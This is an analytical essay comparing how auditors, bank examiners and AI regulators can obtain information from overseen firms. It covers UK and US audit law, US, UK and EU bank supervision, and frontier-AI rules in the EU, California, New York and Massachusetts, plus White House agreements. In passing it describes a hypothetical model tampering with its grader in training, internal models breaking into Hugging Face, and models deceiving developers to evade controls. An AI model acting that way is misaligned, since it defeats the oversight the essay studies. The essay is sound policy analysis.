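Section 499 of the Companies Act 2006 gives a British company's auditor access "at all times" to the company's books, accounts and vouchers. The auditor can also demand information and explanations from any officer or employee, and from people who held those positions during the period in question. If the company has a foreign subsidiary, section 500 requires the British parent to take all reasonable steps to obtain what the auditor needs from it. Legally privileged communications are exempt.

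Under section 501, anyone who knowingly or recklessly gives the auditor materially misleading information commits a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. Failing to answer without delay is also an offence, but the maximum fine is only £1,000. Judged by these penalties alone, a manager with a damaging secret would do much better to refuse than to lie. Other rules reduce this advantage. The auditor can seek an injunction, and must tell shareholders in the audit report if the company failed to provide necessary information. The directors must also state in their annual report that, as far as they know, the auditor is aware of all relevant information.

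American auditors have no general statutory right of this kind. They rely on their contract with the company and on the threat to withhold a clean opinion, which is a statement that the accounts are fair in all material respects. That threat is serious for a listed company because US securities regulators require audited accounts and normally reject them if the auditor has declined to give an opinion.

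After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress tried to make American auditors less dependent on management. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an audit committee of independent directors hires, pays and oversees a listed company's auditor. The committee must also set up a way for employees to raise accounting concerns anonymously, so some bad news can reach directors without passing through management.

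The same act requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify each quarterly and annual report. They must state that they have told the auditor and audit committee about significant weaknesses in financial controls and any fraud involving managers. A wilfully false certification under a related criminal provision carries up to 20 years in prison. Another section forbids officers and directors to coerce, manipulate or mislead an auditor in order to make the accounts materially misleading.

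### Management's word and outside confirmation

Auditors still have to ask managers questions that documents can't answer, such as whether they intend to sell a factory. Managers confirm their answers in a signed letter of management representations, which makes them responsible for any false statement in it. Under American standards, and under the international standards that British auditors follow in adapted form, these statements count as evidence but are not sufficient on their own. If managers refuse to sign the letter, an American auditor cannot give a clean opinion.

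Auditors can check some claims more reliably by asking someone outside the company. If a company claims to have $200 million in a bank account, the auditor writes to the bank. The auditor has to choose which balances to check, send the request and receive the reply directly, because a manager who handled the letters could forge the answer. For financial years ending on or after June 15, 2025, the American standard requires auditors to confirm cash and customer debts this way or to get the information directly from another knowledgeable outside source. The collapse of Wirecard, a German payments company whose reported cash did not exist, showed why these checks matter.

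An overseer of AI developers could use this method to check their use of computing power. Developers rent much of it from cloud companies, whose billing records could reveal a large training run missing from the developer's own list. Some of these companies have invested in the developers they supply, so they would not always be neutral. A developer that owns its data centres has no such supplier to ask. Outsiders may also hold no copy of much of what matters most, including raw chains of thought and the logs of internal AI agents.

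Company auditors do not check AI safety in this way, because their job is to examine the accounts. A clean audit opinion is therefore not evidence that a model is safe. The hypothetical developer's auditor could demand the incident log only if it was relevant to the accounts, for instance if a customer was suing over the fault and the company had to estimate the cost. A director could demand the whole log even if it had no bearing on the accounts, but would first have to know that it existed. The table compares their rights using the six questions about access.

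| Question | Director of a Delaware company | Company auditor |
|---|---|---|
| What may they see? | Corporate records relevant to a director's role | Records and explanations needed to audit the accounts |
| From the source or in summary? | The source on request, but usually management's papers | The source, with some outside confirmation |
| Who selects it? | The director, if they know what to ask for; otherwise management | The auditor |
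| When? | At any time, though enforcing the right in court may take weeks | In Britain "at all times"; in the US as the audit requires |
| What follows a refusal or a false answer? | A court order after a refusal; a board majority can dismiss managers for either | In Britain, a small fine for refusing and possible prison for lying; in the US, no clean opinion after a serious refusal and legal action for misleading the auditor |
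| To whom may they pass it on? | Fellow directors, and often a shareholder they represent | The board, and shareholders through the audit report; in some cases, regulators |

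## Banking law: what examiners may see

A bank examiner may look into any part of a bank's business, while a company auditor may demand only information relevant to the accounts. The examiner may also question employees under oath, which a director cannot do. Examiners return about once a year, even if nobody suspects a problem. Gyges and other critics of voluntary access to AI developers therefore cite bank supervision as the stronger model.

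Three federal agencies supervise banks in the United States. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, which hold a federal charter. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, supervises the state-chartered banks that have joined its system and the holding companies that own banks.

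### How supervisors follow a bank

Every US bank files a call report each quarter, setting out its loans, deposits, losses and capital. The bank must file it without being asked, so the supervisor does not need to know in advance what to look for. All banks use the same format, which lets an analyst pick out one whose property lending has doubled or whose bad loans are unusually few. But the bank supplies the figures, so if managers wrongly record a loan as healthy, the error will carry over into the report.

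On-site examinations test whether the returns are true. Section 1820(d) of title 12 of the U.S. Code requires a full-scope, on-site examination of each insured bank at least once every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks in good condition. A team visits a small bank for a few weeks. The largest banks have resident examiners, who work on one bank full time, read its internal reports and carry out narrower examinations through the year. Resident examiners learn whom to ask and which reports exist. They may also come to see things the way the bank's managers do, so supervisors move them to other banks after some years.

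Examiners rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 on its capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, and give it an overall rating. A bad rating raises the bank's insurance premiums and can block a merger. Examiners also write up individual faults as "matters requiring attention", which the bank's board must make sure are corrected. These findings are not legal orders, but a bank that ignores one risks a worse rating or a formal order.

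### One loan file

A few weeks before examiners visit a bank with, say, 2,000 business loans, they ask for a list of every loan, with its balance, its payment record and the bank's own risk grade. They add up the balances and compare the total with the bank's ledger and its call report. If managers had left a loan off the list, the totals would not match.

The examiners then select the files for the largest loans, loans with warning signs, and another 60 loans at random. If the bank has disguised trouble in 5% of its loans, the random 60 will include at least one of them about 96% of the time. But if only one of the bank's loans is bad, the same sample has a 3% chance of including it. Random sampling is therefore much better at finding repeated problems than isolated ones. An examiner at an AI developer could sample the logs of its internal agents, but would do better to read the records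 of every large training run, since there are few of them and a single one could be dangerous.

One of the 60 files concerns a $12 million loan to a hotel owner who, according to the list, has never missed a payment. The file contains a reassuring memo, a three-year-old appraisal and the papers for two extensions. The account history shows that the bank lent the owner more money with each extension, which the owner used to pay the interest. According to the memo, another lender will soon refinance the hotel. When the examiner asks about this, the loan officer admits that two lenders have already declined.

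The examiner lowers the loan's grade to "substandard", and the bank may have to set aside more money against it. Two other files in the sample show the same practice. That points to a fault in how the bank renews loans, so the examiner drafts a matter requiring attention. Managers can dispute the facts at a final meeting. The report then goes to the directors, who sign to confirm they have read it. After that, they can hardly claim to have relied in good faith on management's assurance that the renewals were sound.

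### The law behind the request

The examiner's basic power over national banks dates from 1864. *Appointment of examiners*, section 481 of title 12 of the U.S. Code, authorises "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" as often as the Comptroller thinks necessary. The examiner does not have to suspect wrongdoing or explain why a file is relevant, and may question officers and agents under oath. Section 1820(c) gives all the federal banking agencies a similar power to take testimony about any matter concerning an insured bank's affairs or ownership.

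These rights extend to affiliates, which are companies under common control with the bank, as far as examiners need to understand how the affiliates affect it. Under section 1844 of the same title of the U.S. Code, the Federal Reserve can demand sworn reports from a bank's holding company and its subsidiaries. It can also examine these companies, though it must rely on other regulators' reports as far as possible. Any law on AI developers would need a similar provision, because otherwise a developer could keep its internal models in a sister company that inspectors had no right to examine.

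As in British company law, lying to the overseer carries a much heavier penalty than refusing to answer. Under the U.S. Code's *Bank entries, reports and transactions*, an employee who makes a false entry in a bank's books to deceive an examiner faces up to 30 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The U.S. Code's *Obstructing examination of financial institution* (2023) sets a maximum of five years in prison for corruptly obstructing an examination. Wilfully defying a Federal Reserve subpoena under section 1844 carries at most one year in prison and a $1,000 fine. When an affiliate refuses to let examiners in, the bank owes up to $5,000 a day before adjustment for inflation. That is less than $2 million a year, which is too little to deter a large bank with something serious to hide.

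The supervisor's next steps are a greater threat to the bank. Under section 481, a national bank can forfeit its franchise if an affiliate refuses access. Under 12 U.S.C. 1818, the agencies can also order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, normally after a hearing, and the FDIC can end its deposit insurance. Supervisors rarely need these powers to get a loan file, because the bank will soon want their approval for something else. Punishments can be much milder than the maximum. K&L Gates' *Obstructing Bank Examinations Is a Costly Crime* (2018) cites a large American bank that settled an obstruction case for $2.5 million.

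### Privileged documents

Bank supervisors say they can see even legally privileged documents, such as a lawyers' report on a serious incident. In 2012 the Federal Reserve's general counsel described its access to banks' most sensitive information as "complete and unfettered". Cleary Gottlieb and six other law firms disputed this in *Banking Regulators' Examination Authority Does Not Override Attorney-Client Privilege*, arguing that only Congress can override the privilege, that it must do so explicitly, and that the bank examination statutes do not mention privilege.

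No court has settled the question. An article in The Bottom Line (2025), a magazine for South Dakota bankers, reports that in its authors' experience supervisors back down when a bank refuses to hand over information, and may look for it elsewhere. The supervisors' claim is therefore weaker in practice than it sounds.

Congress has nevertheless made it safer for banks to hand such documents over. In most courts, a company that shows a privileged document to the government loses the privilege against everyone, as K&L Gates explain, so people suing the company can demand the document too. Under section 1828(x) of title 12 of the U.S. Code, a bank can give its lawyers' report to a supervisor and still withhold it from everyone else.

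AI developers have the same worry. If lawyers had investigated the tampering in the hypothetical training run, the company might keep their report from a regulator for fear that injured customers could then obtain it. A rule like section 1828(x) would remove that reason for refusing. Customers would lose little, since they had no right to the report before the regulator received it.

### Why the findings stay secret

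Examination reports, ratings and letters between a bank and its supervisor are confidential, and a bank generally may not publish even its own rating. An examiner who reveals borrowers' names or their collateral to unauthorised people commits a crime under the U.S. Code's *Disclosure of information from a bank examination report*. Supervisors can also resist disclosing their opinions in lawsuits by invoking the bank examination privilege. *Why the Bank Examination Privilege Doesn't Work as Intended* notes that state protections differ. Michigan's highest court held in 1934 that a state secrecy law did not stop officials from testifying, while a Delaware statute protects supervisory records more strictly than the federal privilege does.

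Secrecy makes it less risky for a bank to be candid. If a bad rating became public, depositors might withdraw their money and cause the failure that the examiners were trying to prevent. But secrecy also prevents the public from judging whether the supervisor is doing its job. Outsiders usually find out what examiners knew only after a bank has collapsed, as they did with Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. The Comptroller may publish an examination report if a national bank has ignored its recommendations for 120 days, but must first give the bank 90 days' notice.

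The rules on disclosing confidential supervisory information may loosen slightly. In summer 2026, the FDIC and OCC proposed letting people disclose it in some circumstances without asking the agency first, according to Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information* (2026).

Secrecy works for a bank supervisor because it can make a bank fix a problem in private, but it doesn't work for an evaluator like METR, whose main power is to publish. AI developers also have no depositors who might panic. A better reason for secrecy is that some findings, such as a way around a model's safeguards, would help attackers.

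Confidential material given to an overseer can be stolen from the overseer's computers. In April 2025 the OCC disclosed that intruders had been reading its officials' emails, some of which concerned the condition of banks. *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the agencies promised to limit how they send and store highly sensitive material, partly by reading it on the bank's premises. They also promised to tell banks about leaks within 72 hours. *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks* (Pape, 2026) notes that banks have only 36 hours to report a serious breach of their own, and that nobody can enforce the agencies' promise. Reading on the premises has an advantage for AI oversight, because an inspector can study a model there without taking away a copy of its weights.

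### Britain and the euro area

British regulators rely more on firms to volunteer information. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, requires a firm to disclose anything about itself "of which the PRA would reasonably expect notice". The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has a nearly identical rule, and senior managers personally owe a similar duty.

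This duty helps with the problem Dye identified, that an overseer cannot tell whether a silent manager is hiding something. A British bank that knows of a serious fault breaks the rule by staying silent, even if nobody has asked about it. But managers decide what the regulator would expect to know, and the regulator may never discover that they decided wrongly. In 2019 Barclays wrote to the FCA that its chief executive, Jes Staley, had not been close to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Staley had approved the letter. Emails held by his former employer contradicted it, and in 2025 a tribunal upheld the FCA's decision to ban him from senior roles in finance.

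Section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets British regulators obtain a report from a "skilled person", usually an accounting, law or consulting firm. The regulator decides what the report must cover. It either appoints the expert or approves the firm's choice, and the firm pays in both cases. The firm and its suppliers must give the expert reasonable help. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly gives a regulator false information can face two years in prison, and a court can punish a refusal as contempt. Unlike the American agencies, British regulators cannot claim a right to privileged documents, because the Act expressly protects them.

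For AI, a skilled-person report would let a regulator without its own machine-learning experts use outside ones. It would also improve on arrangements like Anthropic's with Accenture: the developer would still pay, but it could not narrow the questions or end the work because it disliked the answers. American banks similarly fund the OCC through compulsory fees. Payment can still create some dependence, since an expert may want other work from the firm, and a national bank can avoid the OCC's fees by switching to a state charter.

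The European Central Bank directly supervises the euro area's more than one hundred largest banks. Under the 2013 EU regulation that gave it this role, its inspectors may copy records, demand explanations from staff and enter business premises, without warning if the inspection requires it. If a bank resists, national authorities must help the inspectors and may seal rooms and files. Some countries require a judge's approval for this, but the judge may not question whether the inspection is necessary.

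The ECB normally inspects a bank with a different team from the one that supervises it day to day. Adams and Ferreira's model of boards suggests that this separation helps, because managers can talk more freely to people who are not also building a case against them. But the two teams share most of what they learn, so the benefit is probably small.

### What US agencies changed in 2025 and 2026

The American agencies have kept their legal powers to inspect banks but have begun to use them less. In October 2025 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told staff that her division in Washington would shrink from nearly 500 authorised posts to about 350 by the end of 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed's Bowman Moves to Reduce Bank-Supervision Unit By About 30%* (2025). Most of the Federal Reserve System's examiners work for its regional banks, so this is not a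 30% cut in examiners. In September 2026 the Comptroller, Jonathan Gould, said he was limiting the number of days examiners may spend at a bank, according to Sanneh's *OCC's Gould limiting examiner time at banks* (2026). The same month, the agencies relaxed the conditions for the 18-month examination cycle, a change expected to help nearly 200 banks, according to Law360's *Regulators Expand Examination Cycle For More Banks*.

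The Federal Reserve's *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams 2026) directs examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and not to give excessive attention to procedures and documentation. Reviews that compare several large banks on the same subject now need a senior official's approval. When a bank reports that it has fixed a problem, examiners should normally rely on its internal auditors to confirm the fix, and should not wait to see whether it lasts.

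The standard for findings has also risen. Under the memo, examiners can make a safety-and-soundness finding only for a fault that would create "a significant probability of significant harm" to the bank's finances, or that has already caused such harm. Lesser faults can lead only to nonbinding observations. The OCC and FDIC made similar changes in a joint rule that took effect on November 2, 2026. Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026) explains that the rule defines an unsafe practice as an imprudent one that has caused, or is likely to cause, material financial harm.

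In the imagined bank, the examiner found three bad renewals in 60 files, which is consistent with anything from about 20 to about 280 bad loans among the 2,000. At the low end, the bank would hardly notice the losses. Under the Federal Reserve's new standard, the examiner would therefore probably have to read many more files before issuing a binding finding, and may not have the time. The examiner could still see everything the law allows, but the bank would be free to ignore a nonbinding observation.

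Bowman defended the changes in a statement by the Federal Reserve (2025), saying that they sharpen supervision and do not narrow it. Law360's *FDIC's Hill Says Supervision Rule Won't Tie Examiner Hands* reports that the FDIC's chairman, Travis Hill, has made much the same argument for the joint rule. They have a point, because an examiner who writes up forty gaps in paperwork may have no time left for the one risk that could make the bank fail, or managers may miss it among the other findings. The Federal Reserve now also requires findings specific enough for a typical bank employee to understand. If a bank finds a fault itself and promptly starts a reasonable repair, examiners will normally record only an observation, which gives managers a reason to disclose faults. The American Action Forum, a think tank that sees the joint rule as a way to reduce overreach by examiners, doubts that much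 will change unless the agencies' culture does.

Critics think examiners will now act too late. Michael Barr, Bowman's predecessor, argued for strong supervision in a speech on the day the Federal Reserve published its new principles. In October 2026 the Senate Banking Committee's senior Democrat asked the agencies to scrap the higher standards, warning that the standards could obstruct oversight of AI risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. The critics' best argument is that poor controls usually appear before the losses they cause, so an examiner who must first show that serious losses are likely may have to wait until those losses are hard to prevent. Both sides cite Silicon Valley Bank.

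A similar standard would suit AI developers poorly. A model that tampers with a grader during training may do the company no financial harm, but the incident matters because of what it suggests about later models. An inspector who could act only on probable, measurable harm would have to disregard the incident log.

### Which rights depend on a licence

| Question | US bank examiners | Britain and the euro area |
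|---|---|---|
| What may they see? | All the bank's affairs, and affiliates' where relevant; access to privileged documents is disputed | Similarly wide, but British law protects privileged documents |
| From the source or in summary? | Standard returns, checked against original files | The same, with added expert reports in Britain |
| Who selects it? | The examiner, from a list checked against the ledger | The supervisor; British firms must also volunteer what it would expect to know |
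| When? | At least every 12 or 18 months, and all year at the largest banks | When the supervisor decides; the ECB may come unannounced |
| What follows a refusal or a false answer? | Fines, orders or prison; at worst, loss of the charter or deposit insurance | Fines; in Britain also contempt of court or prison; at worst, loss of authorisation |
| To whom may they pass it on? | The bank's board and other authorities, but seldom the public | Much the same |

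A company cannot operate as a bank without official permission, and few American banks could attract ordinary customers without deposit insurance. Supervisors can therefore set terms before a bank opens. For instance, a foreign bank must promise in writing to let the FDIC examine its affiliates before its American branch or subsidiary can obtain deposit insurance. Supervisors can later threaten to withdraw permission, and a bank that wants to merge or expand has to keep them satisfied.

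AI developers need no comparable licence to train or release a model, so a regulator has none to withhold. Most of the other rights could work without a licence. A legislature could require standard returns, sworn testimony, on-site inspections and skilled-person reports from any company that trains models above a certain size, and make falsifying the records a crime. It could also protect privileged documents that developers hand over. Refusal would be harder to deter without a licence to withdraw, so the law would need fines that grow with the company's size, or a power to hold back a model until inspectors have seen the records they requested.

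## AI law and government agreements: what regulators may demand

Among regulators in Europe and the United States, the European Commission has the power over AI developers that is closest to a bank examiner's. It can demand documents and inspect the models themselves. American states mostly impose reporting duties, which leave a company's managers to decide whether an incident counts and how to describe it. Inspection powers let the regulator's own staff make those judgments. Congress has enacted neither reporting duties nor inspection powers for frontier models, and the federal government relies on promises that companies made at the White House.

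### The European Union's power to look

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. According to the European Commission, it applies to any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Since August 2025 these companies have had to document how they trained and tested each model and give the documents to the Commission's AI Office on request. Developers of models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The Commission could not enforce these rules until August 2, 2026.

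Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission demand a model's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model, using its own staff or outside experts, but only if the answers under Article 91 were not enough or it is investigating a systemic risk. Its request must also state a purpose and reasons, whereas an American bank examiner can open a loan file without such a justification.

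The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what the Commission can access once it has a reason. The regulation took effect on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Access may include a model's weights, its source code and the machines that host it, and may extend to "all levels of access granted to employees". The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. Without those logs, the developer cannot work out which tests they ran and train its next model to pass them.

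These powers cover documents and models but not people or places. Neither article mentions surprise visits, which the European Central Bank can make to banks, or testimony under oath, which American examiners can take. In the hypothetical case of the model that tampered with its grader, the Commission could demand the incident log only if it knew or guessed that the log existed.

The Act is also weak on models that a company uses only internally. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But a company could argue that the Act does not cover internal models, such as the ones that broke into Hugging Face, because they have never reached the EU market.

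Under the AI Act, the maximum fine for refusing to provide information, giving misleading answers or withholding access to a model is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under British company law and American banking law, by contrast, refusing is safer than lying.

A developer with €20 billion in turnover could owe up to €600 million. If a false answer would save it €50 million by avoiding a delay, the maximum fine would deter the lie as long as the chance of detection was above one in twelve. Fines may be much lower in practice, since *Article 101* of the EU AI Act requires them to be proportionate and lets the EU's Court of Justice cancel or reduce them.

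In urgent cases, the Commission can also keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and it makes an initial finding that the developer has broken the Act. This is closer to a bank supervisor's power over a licence than anything in American AI law.

The Commission has started with the mildest of these powers. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that on August 24 the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. Mätzler's firm represents such developers in the EU and had found the office very cooperative until then.

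The AI Office may struggle to do much more. Its evaluation unit has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The office can hire outside experts, but when it judges their independence it must consider any contract they have had with any AI developer over at least the previous 12 months. This is a sensible precaution against conflicts of interest, but it also counts against evaluators such as METR, which know frontier models well because developers have given them access.

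The Commission also needs to learn of incidents when they happen. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post. The Commission has since opened channels for complaints from the public, companies that build on others' models, and whistleblowers.

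### What American states make developers report

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the model for much of the rest. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, along with the results of those assessments. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. They must also send the state a confidential summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

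SB 53 gives officials no right to inspect the model or logs behind a summary they find vague. The attorney general has general subpoena powers and can sue for up to $1 million per violation, but somebody usually has to suspect a violation first. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030. The legislature dropped that requirement to satisfy opponents, according to the *SB 53 APCP analysis* (2025), a legislative committee's summary of the changes.

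The law's definitions give managers further discretion over what to report. California's code, which Counsel Stack reproduces, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A model's deception of its developer to evade controls can count as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt, but only if the behaviour shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Managers at the hypothetical developer could conclude in good faith that tampering with a grader did not meet that test. The state would then receive no report and would not know that the managers had made this decision.

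The law also identifies frontier models by the computing power used to train them, so a developer that finds a way to train an equally dangerous model with less computing power might have no obligations to the state under it.

*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), calls the law a first step but argues that transparency alone is not enough. AEI considers mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good argument against telling developers exactly how to make a model safe, but a weaker one against inspection powers, since an inspector can ask for this month's incident log however much the technology has changed.

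New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 and the legislature then amended, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It closely follows California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one has occurred. The shorter deadline helps, but managers can still delay the report if they are slow to make that determination. The amendments also dropped a ban on releasing models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

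The act creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers and publish annual reports about them. The department also supervises banks and insurers, so the office's staff will have colleagues who know how to examine a company, but this does not give them the powers of bank examiners. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

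### The Massachusetts proposal

A provision that the Massachusetts Senate passed in July 2026 would go further than either law by requiring large developers to hire independent evaluators. Under the text printed as S.3228, a large developer would have to hire an outsider to audit its compliance each year and an evaluator to assess how much catastrophic risk its models pose at least every 120 days.

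Both would have access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of whatever the company publishes. The evaluator could also test the company's most capable models and ask questions, and the company would have to give reasonable responses. In the hypothetical case, an evaluator could ask whether anything unusual had happened in training, then request the log. The company could insist that the evaluator read it on the premises and take no notes.

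The evaluator must say whether the company's risk report is complete and appropriately redacted, and where it disagrees with the company. A public version of the evaluator's report must appear within 30 days. The company may redact it to protect trade secrets or security, but must describe what it removed and why. These rules would make it harder for a company to give the public a different impression of its risks than it gives its evaluators.

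The state would see much less, because the attorney general receives only the redacted copy of the audit report. The company must keep the full report for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterwards, and a court could later order the company to produce it.

Enforcement also has a gap, because the list of violations that carry fines does not mention refusing to give an evaluator access. The fines, again up to $1 million and then $3 million, apply to a company that fails to publish a required document, makes a false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own safety framework. An evaluator who was refused access would probably have to say so in the report, which must describe the information reviewed, and rely on embarrassment to put pressure on the company.

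The company would also choose and pay its evaluator. The provision tries to limit the evaluator's dependence on the company by forbidding payment that varies with the findings and requiring the evaluator to disclose its funding and other recent work for the company. It also requires the attorney general to explore licensing evaluators and to arrange government or pooled funding where money is available. Britain's skilled-person reports address this dependence more directly because the regulator controls the appointment.

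Anthropic supports the proposal, while Google and OpenAI oppose it, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Information. OpenAI wants Massachusetts to copy Illinois, whose May 2026 law requires an annual audit. The company fears confusion, according to Ryan's *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (2026). That complaint is reasonable if every state writes its own rules, but it justifies a common standard rather than weaker requirements.

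The Massachusetts provision on AI audits and evaluations may never become law. It is part of a large economic development bill, and the House version contains nothing on frontier AI. Negotiators from the two chambers have been trying to agree on a text since July 30. The bill dies if they have not agreed by the time the session ends on January 5, 2027 (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026) set January 1 as the start date for the audits and evaluations.

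### Employees who speak up

An employee can tell a regulator that a log exists. Regulators that have a duty to report but no power to inspect tend to lack this information. SB 53 and the Massachusetts proposal both forbid developers to punish certain employees for disclosing dangers, or to use contracts to silence them.

The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who repaired the tampered grader, but whose job was only to make training run smoothly, might not qualify. The employee must also reasonably believe that the company is breaking the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. An employee who has seen one strange log entry may not be sure of either.

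Protected employees may take their concerns to the attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with authority to act. Outside evaluators are not on that list, so the law gives employees no clear protection for sharing a concern with them, even though an evaluator working alongside an employee may be the person best able to understand it. Adding evaluators to the list would be an easy improvement.

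Since August 2, 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, but it is doubtful how much this would help an engineer employed in San Francisco. The US AI Whistleblower Protection Act, as introduced in the Senate in May 2025, would cover employees who report a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, even if the company's conduct broke no other law.

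### Promises at the White House

In August 2026 the largest developers agreed to let the US government review frontier models. The arrangement is voluntary, and the administration decided not to publish it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell which models it covers or whether a company has complied.

On September 29, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and the president of OpenAI, signed a public two-page accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection that each company should have under the accord. The first is controls that monitor its models' capabilities and behavior during training and after release. The second is an internal team that checks that the controls work, and the third is an outside auditor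 or evaluator that checks them again. The fourth is an independent board committee that receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

This arrangement could improve what boards know, because a committee that hears directly from an auditor would depend less on managers to pass on bad news than Blue Bell's directors did. But the accord carries no penalties and gives the government no right to receive the auditor's report. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

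Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not say who can be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits, so stricter rules on qualifications might bring it business. The gap is still real, because one developer could hire METR and give it full access while another hired a consultancy to review a few policies, and both would have kept their promise.

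A White House task force now follows up on the accord. In October it told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On December 3 the six companies agreed to set up their internal monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards in place, and they will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee that reviews compliance. The commitments remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), so a company could meet the December deadline for hiring auditors by signing a contract.

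Efforts to put such duties into law have not succeeded. On the day of the accord, opponents blocked a bill that would have made reviews of frontier models mandatory. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators had been drafting another bill, which would let the government block unsafe models. That bill would also override state AI laws, while a bipartisan House draft would suspend them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A federal law that created weak information rights and cancelled the states' stronger ones could leave overseers worse off.

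In November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a stricter federal law in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier developers would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could block dangerous training, and a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Such a law would prevent Anthropic from withdrawing the access that METR now has by invitation.

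David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg*, an Axios article from December. The term means regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. The worry has some basis because a large developer can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than a new rival can. But a law can exempt small companies, as SB 53 does with its revenue threshold, and a compulsory wait would hold back Anthropic too. It would be fairer to judge the proposal by whom it binds and what it would let inspectors see than by who suggested it.

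The table compares the main instruments using the six questions about access.

| Question | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Massachusetts proposal | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What may the overseer see? | Documents and models, including weights and source code | Frameworks, incident reports and summaries of internal risk | Frameworks and incident reports | Evaluators: necessary materials and the most capable models; the state: reports | Auditors: whatever the company agrees to; the government: nothing specified |
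| From the source or in summary? | Either | Summary | Summary | Source for evaluators, summary for the state | Depends on the auditor's contract |
| Who selects it? | The Commission, if it knows what to request | The developer | The developer | The evaluator, within what is "reasonably necessary" | Not specified |
| When? | By a deadline the Commission sets | Incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger; summaries every three months | Incidents within 72 hours, from January 2027 | Audits yearly, evaluations at least every 120 days | Auditors hired by December 31, 2026, with no date for finishing |
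| What follows a refusal or a false answer? | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; possible removal from the market | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | The same as New York, but no stated fine for refusing an evaluator | No penalty |
| To whom may the overseer pass it on? | Other authorities, with protection for trade secrets | Other officials; the public gets anonymised totals | The public, through annual reports | The public, with redactions | The board committee |

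## Contracts and proposals: the access outside evaluators get

The White House accord leaves each developer and its auditor to settle by contract what the auditor may see. A contract can allow anything from a few days with a finished model to several months inside the company. In 2026 researchers published detailed proposals for the access evaluators should get, and in November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators that grant part of that access.

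### Four levels of assurance

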